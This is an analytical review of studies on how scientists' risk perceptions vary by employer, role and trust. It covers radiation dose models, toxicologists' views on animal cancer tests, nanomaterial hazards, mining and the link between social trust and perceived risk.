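The questionnaire called the threshold option a "quadratic relationship", with minimal effects below some threshold. A quadratic model differs from a threshold model because a tenth of the dose still carries a hundredth of the risk. Barke and colleagues labelled this option the "threshold model" in 2006, but the figures below may include respondents who chose it believing that low doses carry a very small risk rather than none.

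Regulators have long used the linear model. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 2005, more than a decade after the survey, that the evidence for it had strengthened. The National Academies found in 2022 that no alternative had convincingly fitted the main studies better, although recent analyses of Japanese atomic bomb survivors suggested a somewhat flatter curve at low doses.

The argument continues, and a lot of money depends on it. Barke and colleagues cited a government estimate that a waste repository in Nevada would cost $35 billion with a limit of 100 millirem a year (1 millisievert) and over $1 trillion with a limit below a tenth of that. ORISE, a Department of Energy research institute, reported that an article in *Science* had revived the debate in April 2026. By July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed keeping the maximum doses but dropping the rule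 that operators must keep exposures "as low as reasonably achievable". Pappas (2026) explained in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that this principle rests on the linear model. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the Department of Energy had already stopped using it.

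### What the two groups believed

Survey respondents were told that the data on low doses were statistically inconclusive, then asked which model they thought was most likely to be correct and which one regulators should assume when setting public safety standards.

| Answer | Most likely: laboratory staff | Most likely: Union members | For standards: laboratory staff | For standards: Union members |
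|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12.0% | 21.1% | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 9.8% | 17.2% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 12.3% |

The threshold model was the most popular scientific answer in both groups, even among members of an organisation known for its criticism of nuclear power. Only one in ten Union members thought the supralinear model most likely. The idea of two camps with opposite scientific beliefs is therefore wrong, but the groups still differed considerably. Among people with an opinion, the odds of choosing the threshold model were:

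- laboratory staff: 70.2 / (12.0 + 2.6) = 4.81
- Union members: 47.7 / (21.1 + 9.8) = 1.54

Among respondents with an opinion, 83% of the laboratory staff chose the threshold model, compared with 61% of the Union members. The odds ratio is 4.81 / 1.54, or about 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 4.0. Counting "don't know" as not choosing the threshold model lowers the ratio to 2.6, so the result doesn't depend much on how one treats the undecided.

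This ratio is not adjusted for field, sex or age. Field is the main concern, because the Union group had many more life scientists, who saw greater nuclear risks in the 1990 survey. But that imbalance alone could produce a gap of 22 percentage points only if almost no life scientist in either group favoured the threshold model, and some did. Field probably accounts for only part of the difference.

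### The precautionary shift

A scientist who thinks the threshold model most likely can still want regulators to assume the linear one, because an overly strict rule wastes money, while an overly loose one causes cancers. Barke and colleagues used the term "precautionary shift" for recommending a safety standard that assumes more danger than one thinks most likely.

Excluding "don't know" answers, 53.1% of the laboratory staff and 50.2% of the Union members made a precautionary shift. Fewer than 1% of either group shifted in the opposite direction. Among all those who believed in the threshold model and answered both questions, 38% wanted standards based on it, 45% preferred the linear model and 17% preferred the supralinear one. Most people who didn't know which model was correct still recommended one, and nearly all of them chose the linear or supralinear model.

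The similarity of the two percentages is a little misleading. Someone who already believes in the supralinear model has no more cautious option to choose, and the Union had more of these people. Excluding them would put the Union's rate at about 57% and the laboratories' at about 55%. Union members were also about twice as likely as laboratory staff to want standards based on the supralinear model.

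Not every shift was necessarily a sign of caution. About six in ten were from the threshold model to the linear one, which regulators already used. Some respondents may have thought that regulators should keep the existing rule until it was proven wrong. If regulators had been using a different model, the survey might have found fewer shifts.

Even so, the shift is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask scientists only about regulation, because their policy advice can be a poor guide to how much danger they perceive. The standards question alone would suggest that just over a quarter of the laboratory staff accepted the threshold model, but 70% thought it was the most likely model.

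### Who made the shift

To find out what kind of person makes a precautionary shift, Barke and colleagues fitted regressions to people who already shared a scientific belief. For those who thought the threshold model most likely, the first part of the analysis had the form

log(odds of recommending supralinear rather than threshold) = a + b₁ × egalitarian values + b₂ × acceptance of imposed risk + … + g × group

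where "group" records whether the person came from a laboratory or the Union. The second part did the same for a move from the threshold to the linear model, and a separate regression covered people who thought the linear model most likely.

The team measured egalitarian values with three statements, one of which was that society needs a "fairness revolution" to distribute goods more equally. It used four others to measure whether people thought it acceptable to impose risks on individuals without their consent, for instance if the risk is small or those harmed are compensated. "Scientific optimism" meant confidence that science is objective and the best way to understand nature. The table gives odds ratios for a one-point increase on a seven-point scale, except in the last row, which compares the two groups. An asterisk marks statistical significance.

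| Predictor | Threshold to supralinear | Threshold to linear | Linear to supralinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian values | 1.35* | 0.96 | 1.38* |
| Acceptance of imposed risk | 0.73* | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Preference for decisions by experts | 0.78* | 0.73* | 1.03 |
| Economy before environment | 0.78* | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| Scientific optimism | 1.18 | 1.16* | 0.69* |
| Belief that science changes by revolutions | 1.27* | 1.07 | 1.31* |
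| Group | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

People with egalitarian values were more likely to recommend the supralinear model, and people who accepted imposed risks or put the economy before the environment were less likely to move to it from the threshold model. Optimists about science tended to end up at the linear model from either side, while people who thought that science advances by overturning old theories more often chose the most cautious option. Someone who expects today's knowledge to be overturned has a reason to want a wide safety margin. Political ideology modestly predicted the shift when Barke and colleagues used it alone, but not once they included the other values.

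Group membership did not predict any of the three shifts, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because the estimates are imprecise. For the move from threshold to supralinear, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, so membership could have lowered the odds by about 40% or raised them by about 90%. The regression also holds constant the values on which the two groups differed most. Union members averaged 4.5 on the egalitarian scale and laboratory staff 3.0, a gap large enough to raise the odds of that shift by a factor of about 1.6. If working at a laboratory makes people less egalitarian, adjusting for egalitarian values removes part of the laboratory's influence from the estimate. Age had the opposite effect, since the Union members were older and older people were less likely to shift from the threshold model. This may help explain why the overall rates were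 so close.

The regressions explain only the shift. If a Sandia engineer and a Union member both think the threshold model is most likely, the first regression helps to predict which of them will recommend a stricter standard. It can't show why 70% of laboratory staff held that belief but only 48% of Union members did. Values might account for that difference too, but testing the idea would require a regression with scientific belief as the outcome. Barke and colleagues did not report one, so the odds ratio of 3.1 remains unexplained.

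The regressions leave most of the variation in the shift unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit) of about 0.17. The regression for people who preferred the linear model covers 358 respondents, but by the paper's percentages only about 287 people thought that model most likely. That regression's results deserve less weight until someone explains the extra cases.

The published version, *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms* (Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke, 2007), also found that precaution was common in both groups and that values explained a modest part of the choice of standard. For another paper, *The Precautionary Principle in Context*, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2007) surveyed randomly chosen American and European subscribers to *Science* about radiation and climate change. Scientists who were more certain of their views showed less precaution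 on radiation but more on climate. Precaution therefore seems to vary with the hazard, and it may depend on what the scientist is certain of. Someone who is sure that low doses are harmless has little reason to want a strict limit, while someone who is sure that emissions cause warming has good reason to want deep cuts.

### An employer compared with an advocacy group

Comparing laboratory staff with members of the Union of Concerned Scientists probably exaggerates any difference by employer. People join the Union largely because they share its concerns, and nobody has to join to earn a living, so membership indicates a person's opinions much more directly than a job does. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues chose the two groups because they expected the groups to disagree, and Barke and colleagues warned against generalising from these groups to all scientists.

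The Union is a membership group, not an employer. About 39% of its members in the survey worked or had last worked at universities and colleges, 18% in private practice or consulting, 12% in industrial firms, and 5% at federally funded research centres, a category that includes the national laboratories. The researchers would have counted a Union member at a national laboratory as a critic or as a laboratory scientist, depending on which mailing list they drew the name from.

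Isolating the effect of the employer would require comparing laboratory scientists with similar scientists elsewhere, whether or not they belong to any organisation. Ordinary university scientists probably fall between the laboratories and the Union. If 72% of those with an opinion had favoured the threshold model, about halfway between the two groups, the odds ratio for laboratory against university scientists would have been 1.9, compared with 3.1 for laboratory scientists against Union members. The 72% is a guess, but the example shows how much the result depends on the comparison group.

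However, Lynn found an odds ratio of 6.8 between industry and government scientists in a study that did not recruit through a campaigning organisation, so large gaps can appear without such recruitment. The laboratory sample also mixed weapons laboratories with laboratories that did mostly other research, such as Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest. If working on nuclear weapons affects how people see nuclear risks, including staff from those other laboratories would have diluted the effect.

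The survey data would have allowed a better test, comparing engineers and physicists at Sandia with those at Lawrence Berkeley. Both laboratories had the same government sponsor, but only Sandia worked on weapons, and the comparison would not have involved an advocacy group. The 1994 report and the 2006 paper both pool the four laboratories instead.

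## Nuclear plants, chemicals and nanotechnology since 1991

Neither of the two American nuclear surveys gave a reliable estimate of how much risk perception differed by employer. Studies of other countries and hazards better show how widely the pattern holds. In surveys of toxicologists, who study the harmful effects of chemicals, those in industry tended to see less danger than those at universities, though the gap was smaller in Canada and Britain than in the United States. In nanotechnology, risk perception varied more clearly with the work scientists did than with their type of employer.

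### Nuclear workers and hospital staff

European researchers surveyed nuclear employees several times after 1990, but compared them with one another or with the general public, not with similar scientists elsewhere. Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg (1991), in *Knowledge and Risk Perception Among Nuclear Power Plant Employees*, studied 236 people from ten professional groups at two Swedish plants. These employees judged the radiation risk in their own jobs to be about average compared with other risks, and those who knew less about radiation saw more risk. Most were satisfied with safety at work, and those who were not were mainly temporary workers employed by outside contractors. Their different employer may not explain their dissatisfaction, since they may also have had different jobs or less training than the permanent staff. Workers' views of their own safety may also differ from their views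 of the danger a plant poses to nearby towns.

Employees who stressed consequences when they defined risk gave higher risk ratings. Two groups can therefore give different ratings because one is thinking about how bad an accident would be and the other about how likely it is.

In *Risk perception among nuclear power plant personnel*, researchers from Finland asked 428 plant employees the same questions that earlier surveys had asked the public. The employees rated nuclear plants as safer and a serious accident as less likely than the public did, but their training also differed.

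A more informative Belgian study, *Radiation risk perception* (2014), compared 332 experts who were regularly exposed to radiation with 1,020 lay people. The experts saw less risk than the public in nuclear waste and in an accident at a nuclear installation, but more risk in medical X-rays and natural radiation, so a general habit of playing down radiation can't explain the difference. Knowledge might explain it, because the pattern isn't specific to Belgium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012), most radiation experts rate the risk of nuclear power lower than the public does, and the risks of X-rays and radon gas higher.

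A smaller Belgian survey complicates that explanation. *Risk perception of ionising radiation among hospital personnel* covered 81 professionals from five major hospitals, who thought medical X-rays less risky for an ordinary citizen than the public did, whereas the radiation experts thought them riskier. The hospital staff may have known less about radiation doses than the experts did, been more aware of how useful X-rays are, or judged their own workplace's technology leniently. It's hard to say which from a separate survey of 81 people.

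Perko, Adam and Stassen (2015), in *The differences in perception of radiological risks*, compared new and experienced employees in the nuclear sector with members of the public who had no experience of radiological risks. Both groups of employees saw more risk in X-rays than in a nuclear accident, while the public saw more risk in an accident. New employees already showed this pattern, so years of work in the sector can't have produced it, although their education might have. The study also found that people with more experience of radiation perceived less risk, so time in the job could still have had some influence.

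### Toxicologists in three countries

The surveys of toxicologists are closer to a proper test, because each one drew its industry, university and government scientists from a single professional society. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) set out to compare toxicologists with the public, and also found a difference by employer. They surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. One question was whether we can be reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it causes cancer in animals. Lynn had asked almost the same question a few years earlier.

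Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada in 1993 and reported the results in *Intuitive Toxicology II* (1995). They wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian toxicology society and received 150 replies. In 1994 they wrote to all 857 members of the British society and received 312 replies, which they analysed in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). The table shows the percentage in each group who agreed with the cancer statement and, for Canada and Britain, with a more general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

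| Survey and statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, cancer | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada, cancer | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain, cancer | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| Canada, general | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
| Britain, general | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least likely to accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in people. The odds ratios for industry against university toxicologists are:

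- United States: (22.0 / 78.0) / (48.9 / 51.1) = 0.29
- Canada: (42.1 / 57.9) / (58.3 / 41.7) = 0.52
- Britain: (29.7 / 70.3) / (39.3 / 60.7) = 0.65

The American figure is close to Lynn's (0.34), so two separate samples of American scientists gave nearly the same result. The Canadian and British surveys provide weaker evidence, because neither alone rules out an odds ratio of 1 on this question. Each Canadian group had only 37 to 60 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.2. The British interval is about 0.4 to 1.2. Combining the two surveys gives a ratio of about 0.6 with an upper limit close to 1, so there is probably a difference outside the United States, but it may be small.

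Government toxicologists varied in how closely they agreed with academic or industry toxicologists, as government scientists had in the earlier surveys. In the United States and Canada, they answered much as the academics did. In Britain, their answers fell between those of the academics and the industry toxicologists on the cancer statement, and were close to industry's on the general one.

### Confidence in animal tests

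Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of the American paper (Neil is Kraus under a later name), reported that industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than other toxicologists in animal tests generally, and less only when a test showed that a chemical caused cancer. In Canada, agreement with the statement about cancer was lower than agreement with the general statement by 26 percentage points among industry toxicologists and 13 among academics. In Britain, it was 22 points lower among industry toxicologists and 2 points higher among academics.

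Motivated reasoning would produce this result. A company benefits when tests clear its products and loses money when they find cancer, so its scientists have an interest in trusting the favorable results more. But a scientist can also have good reasons to accept one statement and reject the other. Animal cancer studies often use very high doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that such studies overestimate the risk to people because some effects occur only at those doses. Industry toxicologists also had more experience with testing, so they may have known more about how such tests can mislead.

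The British survey also raises a question about the larger gap Lynn found between industry and government scientists, which was over whether carcinogens have a safe threshold. Slovic and his co-authors asked separately about carcinogens that damage genes and those that work in other ways. About 32% of the toxicologists believed in a safe threshold for the first type and 76% for the second. Lynn's interviewees answered for carcinogens in general. If industry scientists had mostly worked with the second type and government scientists with the first, they could have given different answers without disagreeing about any particular chemical.

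A better test would give everyone the same data. The Canadian and British surveys gave respondents the results of four animal studies of one unnamed chemical, which an American expert panel had already assessed. Only eight respondents in each country matched the panel's conclusion on all four. Canadian toxicologists who saw high risk in nuclear power plants tended to see stronger evidence of cancer in these studies, as did women. Competent people evidently interpreted the same results differently, so an employer could have some influence. Slovic and colleagues did not discuss how these interpretations varied by employer.

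### How British toxicologists rated other risks

The British toxicologists also rated the risk that 29 hazards posed to an average exposed citizen. Academics tended to give the highest ratings. They were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in six hazards: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. Industry toxicologists did not exceed any other group by that margin on any hazard. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce about one gap that large, in either direction, among 29 ratings. The six results aren't independent, though, because people who rate one hazard high tend to rate others high too.

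A chemical or drug company has an obvious interest in how people see drugs and workplace chemicals but little reason to care about suntanning. The gap covered all of these risks, which suggests that part of it came from a difference in the groups' general outlook on risk. Industry may attract people who worry less about most things.

The higher share of women among the academics can't explain much of the gap. Women made up 38% of the academics but only 23% of the industry toxicologists, and they gave higher ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards. But if women were 20 points more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in something, the difference in staffing would add only 3 points. And for chemical pollution in the workplace, men and women gave the same ratings, yet academics and industry toxicologists were still more than 15 points apart. Industrial employers are also more directly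 responsible for this hazard than for the other five.

Differences in experience are harder to dismiss. In both Canada and Britain, academics spent more time on research and had less experience of risk assessment. Slovic and colleagues concluded from the British data that the differences by employer were real, but that separating their causes would require research designed for that purpose.

Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, put similar questions to 19 senior managers of a major chemical company in the United Kingdom. The managers saw less risk than British toxicologists as a whole. Their views were similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government and unlike those of academic toxicologists. The similarity between managers and industry toxicologists is striking because industry toxicologists presumably share more training with academic toxicologists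 than with managers. But 19 managers from one company could easily be unusual, and senior managers are probably a highly selected group.

### Nanotechnology

Nanomaterials are materials engineered at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. They can be more reactive than the same substance in bulk, and tiny particles can enter cells. When researchers began to survey scientists about nanomaterials, much less was known about their hazards than about those of radiation or common industrial chemicals.

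*Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 404 American and Canadian experts in 2010. The experts came from three groups: scientists and engineers who develop nanomaterials, scientists who study the hazards to health and the environment, and people in government agencies who assess or manage the risks. They rated 14 situations, such as nanomaterials in cosmetics or in factory emissions, from "almost no risk" to "high risk". The researchers combined the answers into an index with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

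| Group | Replies | At universities | In government | Say benefits greatly outweigh risks | Average on risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 180 | 82% | 8% | 61% | −0.20 |
| Hazard scientists | 121 | 89% | 1% | 44% | 0.07 |
| Regulatory group | 103 | 0% | 97% | 28% | 0.26 |

Developers saw the least risk and the regulatory group saw the most, a moderate gap of 0.46 standard deviations. A randomly chosen member of the regulatory group would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were the same.

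The employer columns show that more than four in five of both the developers and the hazard scientists worked at universities, so type of employer can't account for the difference between them. The result is therefore mainly about roles, such as those of a chemist who makes a new particle and a toxicologist who tests it on cells. The survey provides little evidence about companies, since only about a tenth of the developers worked outside universities and government.

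However, role is difficult to separate from field and sex. About 85% of the developers had backgrounds only in the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the hazard scientists, and 89% of the developers were men, compared with 60% of the hazard scientists. When Beaudrie and colleagues adjusted for sex, education and year of degree, the difference between developers and hazard scientists was no longer statistically significant. The difference between developers and the regulatory group remained after that adjustment but disappeared once they also adjusted for field and employer. Employer had almost no association with perceived risk in that model.

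This does not show that working for government makes no difference. Nearly everyone in the regulatory group worked for government and almost nobody outside it did, so a regression could do little to separate the effect of being in the group from the effect of government employment. The group also included some staff of federal research institutes and national laboratories, whose role may have been quite different from a regulator's.

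Attitudes predicted perceived risk best. People saw more risk in nanomaterials if they saw more risk in ten other technologies, considered the risks of nanomaterials new and uncertain, or preferred precautionary regulation. Beaudrie and colleagues concluded that these attitudes, rather than group membership itself, explained the differences between groups. This conclusion goes a bit too far, because regulating a poorly understood material may itself make people more precautionary. Saying that a material poses new risks is also close to saying that it is risky.

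The three groups gave similar ratings to the ten other technologies, which included nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. Developers and regulators differed mainly over nanomaterials, which the developers made and the regulators had to control. The British toxicologists, by contrast, also differed over alcohol and suntanning. For nanotechnology, then, people's relationship to the particular hazard explains the differences better than a general outlook on risk does. These results call for some caution because only 16% of the developers replied, compared with about a third of the other groups.

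Fieldwork in university laboratories supports the distinction between roles. For *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* (Johansson and Boholm, 2017), Johansson spent a year among nanoscientists in Sweden and another in California, where he also studied toxicologists. He interviewed 74 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists, observed their experiments and joined them at lunch. Both groups followed the same laboratory safety norms. But the nanoscientists played down the risks and spoke of their materials with affection, while the toxicologists emphasised uncertainty and thought some materials might be highly dangerous.

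Johansson and Boholm attribute the contrast to the culture of each discipline. They also describe earlier interviews by Maria Powell, who thought the scientists saw their social roles differently, some as agents of innovation and others as protectors of health. Both explanations could apply inside a company as well as a university. A firm's toxicologists might worry more than its product designers, and a survey that grouped them all under "industry" would not show the difference.

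### Mining and other hazards

In mining, company staff did not consistently see less risk than university experts. *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry* (Song and Zhang, 2022) surveyed 220 miners and 86 managers at two Chinese lead and zinc mines, along with 96 experts from 20 universities. Managers gave the risk of accidents the highest average rating (3.88), followed by the experts (3.71) and the miners (3.55), although Song and Zhang had expected the experts to give the lowest rating and the miners the highest. For occupational diseases, the experts gave the highest rating (4.14), while the miners (3.90) and managers (3.88) gave almost the same rating.

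The managers saw more risk than the university experts in accidents and less in occupational disease. One possible reason is that accidents are hard for managers to overlook. China's non-coal mines had 265 accidents in 2021, with 325 deaths, and managers have to deal with the consequences immediately. A disease from dust or metals may take years to appear, and the miner may have left by then. Song and Zhang did not test this explanation. The managers also differed from the experts in education and daily work, so this study, like the nuclear ones, does not isolate the effect of the employer.

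Still, the explanation fits Neil and colleagues' point about chemicals, that differences by employer arise from scientific ambiguity. An employer has less influence over what its staff believe about a hazard if they regularly see the harm themselves. Research on the North Sea oil and gas industry points in a similar direction, although it concerned expertise and not employers. *Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that experts and non-experts there judged hazardous events in much the same way, and that the North Sea researchers suggested larger gaps may be more typical of extreme hazards.

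Krewski and colleagues also ran their own survey of 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists. They reported that perceived health risks varied by "professional affiliation", which, given the sample, appears to mean profession rather than employer. Unlike the earlier surveys of toxicologists, theirs found no difference between men and women.

Scientists with the same type of employer can disagree a great deal when the evidence is uncertain. Spruijt, Knol and colleagues (2015), in *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice*, asked 32 specialists to rank statements about how experts should advise governments on electromagnetic fields from sources such as mobile phones and power lines. Universities and research institutes employed 23 of them and industry only two, so the study can't show whether experts at companies differ from those at universities. The largest cluster,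 13 experts, thought current policies inadequate and wanted precautionary measures. Another 16 fell into two clusters that saw no need for such measures. Experts' clusters were closely associated with how uncertain they thought the health risks were.

### Results by study

The odds ratios in the table are for agreement with the statement about cancer in animals and humans.

| Study | Groups compared | What separates the groups | Direction and size |
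|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear plants, 1991 | Ten professional groups | Job and knowledge | Less knowledge went with more perceived risk |
| Nuclear plant staff, Finnish researchers | Employees and public | Employer and training | Employees rated plants safer |
| Belgian radiation experts, 2014 | Experts and public | Job and training | Experts lower on nuclear accidents and waste, higher on X-rays |
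| Belgian hospitals | Staff and public | Employer and training | Staff lower on X-rays |
| US toxicologists, 1992 | Industry and universities | Employer, experience | Industry lower; odds ratio 0.29 |
| Canadian toxicologists, 1993 | Industry and universities | Employer, experience | Industry lower; odds ratio 0.52, uncertain |
| British toxicologists, 1994 | Industry and universities | Employer, experience, sex | Industry lower; odds ratio 0.65, uncertain; gaps above 15 points on 6 of 29 hazards |
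| UK chemical company, 1998 | Managers and toxicologists | Job and employer | Managers lower than toxicologists overall, close to those in industry and government |
| Nanotechnology survey, 2010 | Developers and hazard scientists | Role, field, sex | Developers lower by 0.27 standard deviations |
| Nanotechnology survey, 2010 | Developers and regulatory group | Role, employer, field, sex | Developers lower by 0.46 standard deviations |
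| Nanotechnology fieldwork, 2003–2009 | Nanoscientists and toxicologists | Role and field | Nanoscientists lower; no numerical estimate |
| Chinese mining, 2022 | Managers and university experts | Job and employer | Managers higher on accidents by 0.17 points, lower on disease by 0.26 |

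## Trust and perceived risk since 1990

People tend to rate a hazard as less risky when they trust those who manage it, an attitude psychologists call social trust. This trust could lead equally knowledgeable people with different employers to judge a risk differently. For example, an engineer who trusts the power company she works for may see less danger in its reactors than an equally trained engineer at a university, because she expects her colleagues to prevent accidents. But most of the evidence comes from surveys of the public. The correlation is modest, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

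### Trust in the 1990 survey

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues reviewed five years of congressional hearings on nuclear and chemical waste and chose seven kinds of participant to ask about. Respondents in Colorado and New Mexico imagined that the nation had just reached a controversial decision about such waste and rated how much they would trust statements from each kind of participant, from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 10 (completely trustworthy). The table gives the average ratings.

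| Source of the statement | General public | Scientists | Business members | State legislators | Sierra Club members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University research scientists | 6.7 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| National laboratory scientists | 5.8 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| National environmental groups | 6.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
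| Department of Energy | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Nuclear power plants | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Chemical companies | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The scientists trusted national laboratory scientists (7.3) almost as much as university scientists (7.5), but gave nuclear plant spokespersons 3.8. The wording may explain part of that gap, because respondents rated *scientists* at universities and laboratories but *spokespersons* for everyone else. A physicist might trust a power company's engineers but doubt its press office. Even the business members gave chemical company spokespersons 3.9.

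Jenkins-Smith and his co-authors then used the public's trust ratings to predict perceived risk on the five-point scale, where 1 means extreme risk and 5 means no risk. For nuclear energy production, the statistically significant part of the model was:

rating = a + 0.09 × trust in nuclear plants + 0.04 × trust in laboratory scientists − 0.08 × trust in environmental groups

Each extra point of trust in nuclear plant spokespersons went with a risk rating 0.09 points higher, where higher ratings mean less perceived risk. Between 1 and 10 on the trust scale, the predicted rating rises by about 0.8, roughly from "a lot of risk" to just short of "some risk". For the same increase in trust in environmental groups, the predicted rating is about 0.7 lower, which means more perceived risk.

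These are differences between extremes, and the whole model explained only 11% of the variation in the public's ratings of nuclear energy production. Going by the published percentages, those ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.05 points, and it would still be about 0.99 among people with identical trust scores. Knowing whom somebody trusts therefore improves a guess about their perceived risk only slightly. The models for the three stages of waste management explained even less, between 6% and 10%.

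Trust in the Department of Energy had no significant relationship with perceived risk at any stage, which surprised the researchers, since the department was responsible for much of the waste. This may be because people who trusted nuclear plants also tended to trust the department. In a model that includes both kinds of trust, their shared association with perceived risk may appear only under trust in the plants. Trust in university scientists, the public's favourite source, had no significant relationship with perceived risk either.

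The trust ratings explain little of why the scientists saw less risk than the public. The two groups gave nuclear plants nearly the same trust score. The scientists trusted laboratory scientists 1.5 points more than the public did, and environmental groups 0.9 points less. With the public's coefficients, these differences predict a gap of about 0.12 points in perceived risk, but the actual gap for nuclear energy production was 0.69 points.

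Later in the report, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues added trust to a larger model of perceived nuclear waste risk that also included values, ideology, radiation knowledge, age and beliefs about the environment. The relationship with trust disappeared among the public, but among the scientists, trust in nuclear plants still predicted lower perceived risk, with a standardised coefficient of 0.153. A scientist whose trust was one standard deviation (2.1 points) higher rated the risk about 0.15 standard deviations lower, or slightly more than a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

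Some of the controls in this model come close to restating the outcome. They include whether respondents thought existing technology could reduce the risks of nuclear waste to acceptable levels, and whether they thought the only solution was to stop producing it. A person who trusts nuclear engineers will probably believe that their technology works, so controlling for that belief may remove part of the effect of trust. The public's result is therefore weak evidence against an influence of trust. The scientists' result is more impressive because the relationship held despite these strict controls. The researchers did not report whether scientists in federal organisations trusted nuclear plants more than university scientists did, which would have made the result more useful.

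### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

One explanation for the correlation is that people use trust to judge hazards they cannot assess themselves. Few people can assess a reactor's cooling system, but most have an opinion about whether its operators are competent and honest. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, reasoned that trust should then matter most for hazards people know little about. They asked 91 participants to rate the risks and benefits of 25 technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities in charge.

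As predicted, trust correlated strongly with perceived risks and benefits for hazards that participants knew little about, but not significantly for familiar ones. The usual tendency to see risky things as less beneficial also weakened once the researchers controlled for trust. If trust makes a technology seem both safer and more useful, it would explain some of that tendency.

With 91 people, however, a correlation has to be at least about 0.21 to reach statistical significance. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that the two measures have in common.) If the real correlation between trust and perceived risk for the familiar hazards were 0.2, a study of this size would miss it about half the time. Some of the familiar hazards that seemed to show no correlation may therefore have had a weak one.

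A much larger replication by Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, did not find the contrast. They registered their analysis in advance and asked 1,070 people the original questions about 33 risks. The participants were students in Germany and the Netherlands and online survey workers in the United States. Participants who trusted the authorities more gave lower risk ratings on average, with a correlation of −0.22, so trust and perceived risk shared about 5% of their variation.

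Pauer and colleagues compared the effect of trust at different levels of self-rated knowledge. The standardised coefficient was −0.15 when people's knowledge of a risk was one standard deviation below their own average across the 33 risks, and −0.18 when it was one standard deviation above. The difference was statistically significant and ran in the opposite direction from the one found in 2000, but it was so small that trust mattered about equally whether or not people felt they knew much about a hazard.

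The original finding may have been a fluke of a small sample. Pauer and his co-authors also suggested that the pattern could have changed since 2000, because the internet lets people look up hazards without relying on the authorities. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and someone who has read a few alarming articles may feel as well informed as a specialist.

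An exploratory analysis suggested instead that trust was slightly more important when people felt they had less control over a risk than they wanted. The coefficient was −0.13 at low control and −0.10 at high control. The difference was clearer for risks that people often encountered in their own lives. This makes sense if people look to the authorities when they can't protect themselves, but the difference is small and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis.

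### A general attitude behind both

The correlation might also exist without any influence of trust on perceived risk. Someone who likes a technology may conclude that it is safe and that its regulators are doing a good job, while someone who dislikes it may conclude the opposite. Eiser, Miles and Frewer proposed this for food technologies in 2002. If general attitude toward a technology had a correlation of 0.55 with both trust and perceived safety, it would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between the two (0.55 × 0.55), even if neither affected the other.

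Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used three sets of data on British public attitudes to genetically modified food to compare two models. Trust in regulation influences how acceptable people find the food in the first model, while acceptability influences trust in the second. The second model fitted better, and they concluded that trust was more an expression of people's acceptance than a cause of it. People's general feeling about the food, good or bad, accounted for a large part of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common.

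The American survey of 1990 offers some support. Members of the public who thought the environment was close to disaster trusted nuclear plants, the Department of Energy and national laboratory scientists less, and environmental groups more. They also saw more risk in nuclear waste. A general worry about the environment could produce all these answers, and it would explain why the relationship with trust disappeared in the larger model. It would also change the meaning of the risk–benefit result from 2000, since controlling for trust would indirectly control for attitude.

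But a better-fitting model of survey answers given at one time doesn't prove which came first. Trust measured before an event is more informative. Pauer and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in experts and decision-makers five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident predicted their responses to risk afterwards. The accident therefore can't have created both the trust and the responses, but an earlier favourable attitude to nuclear power could have influenced both.

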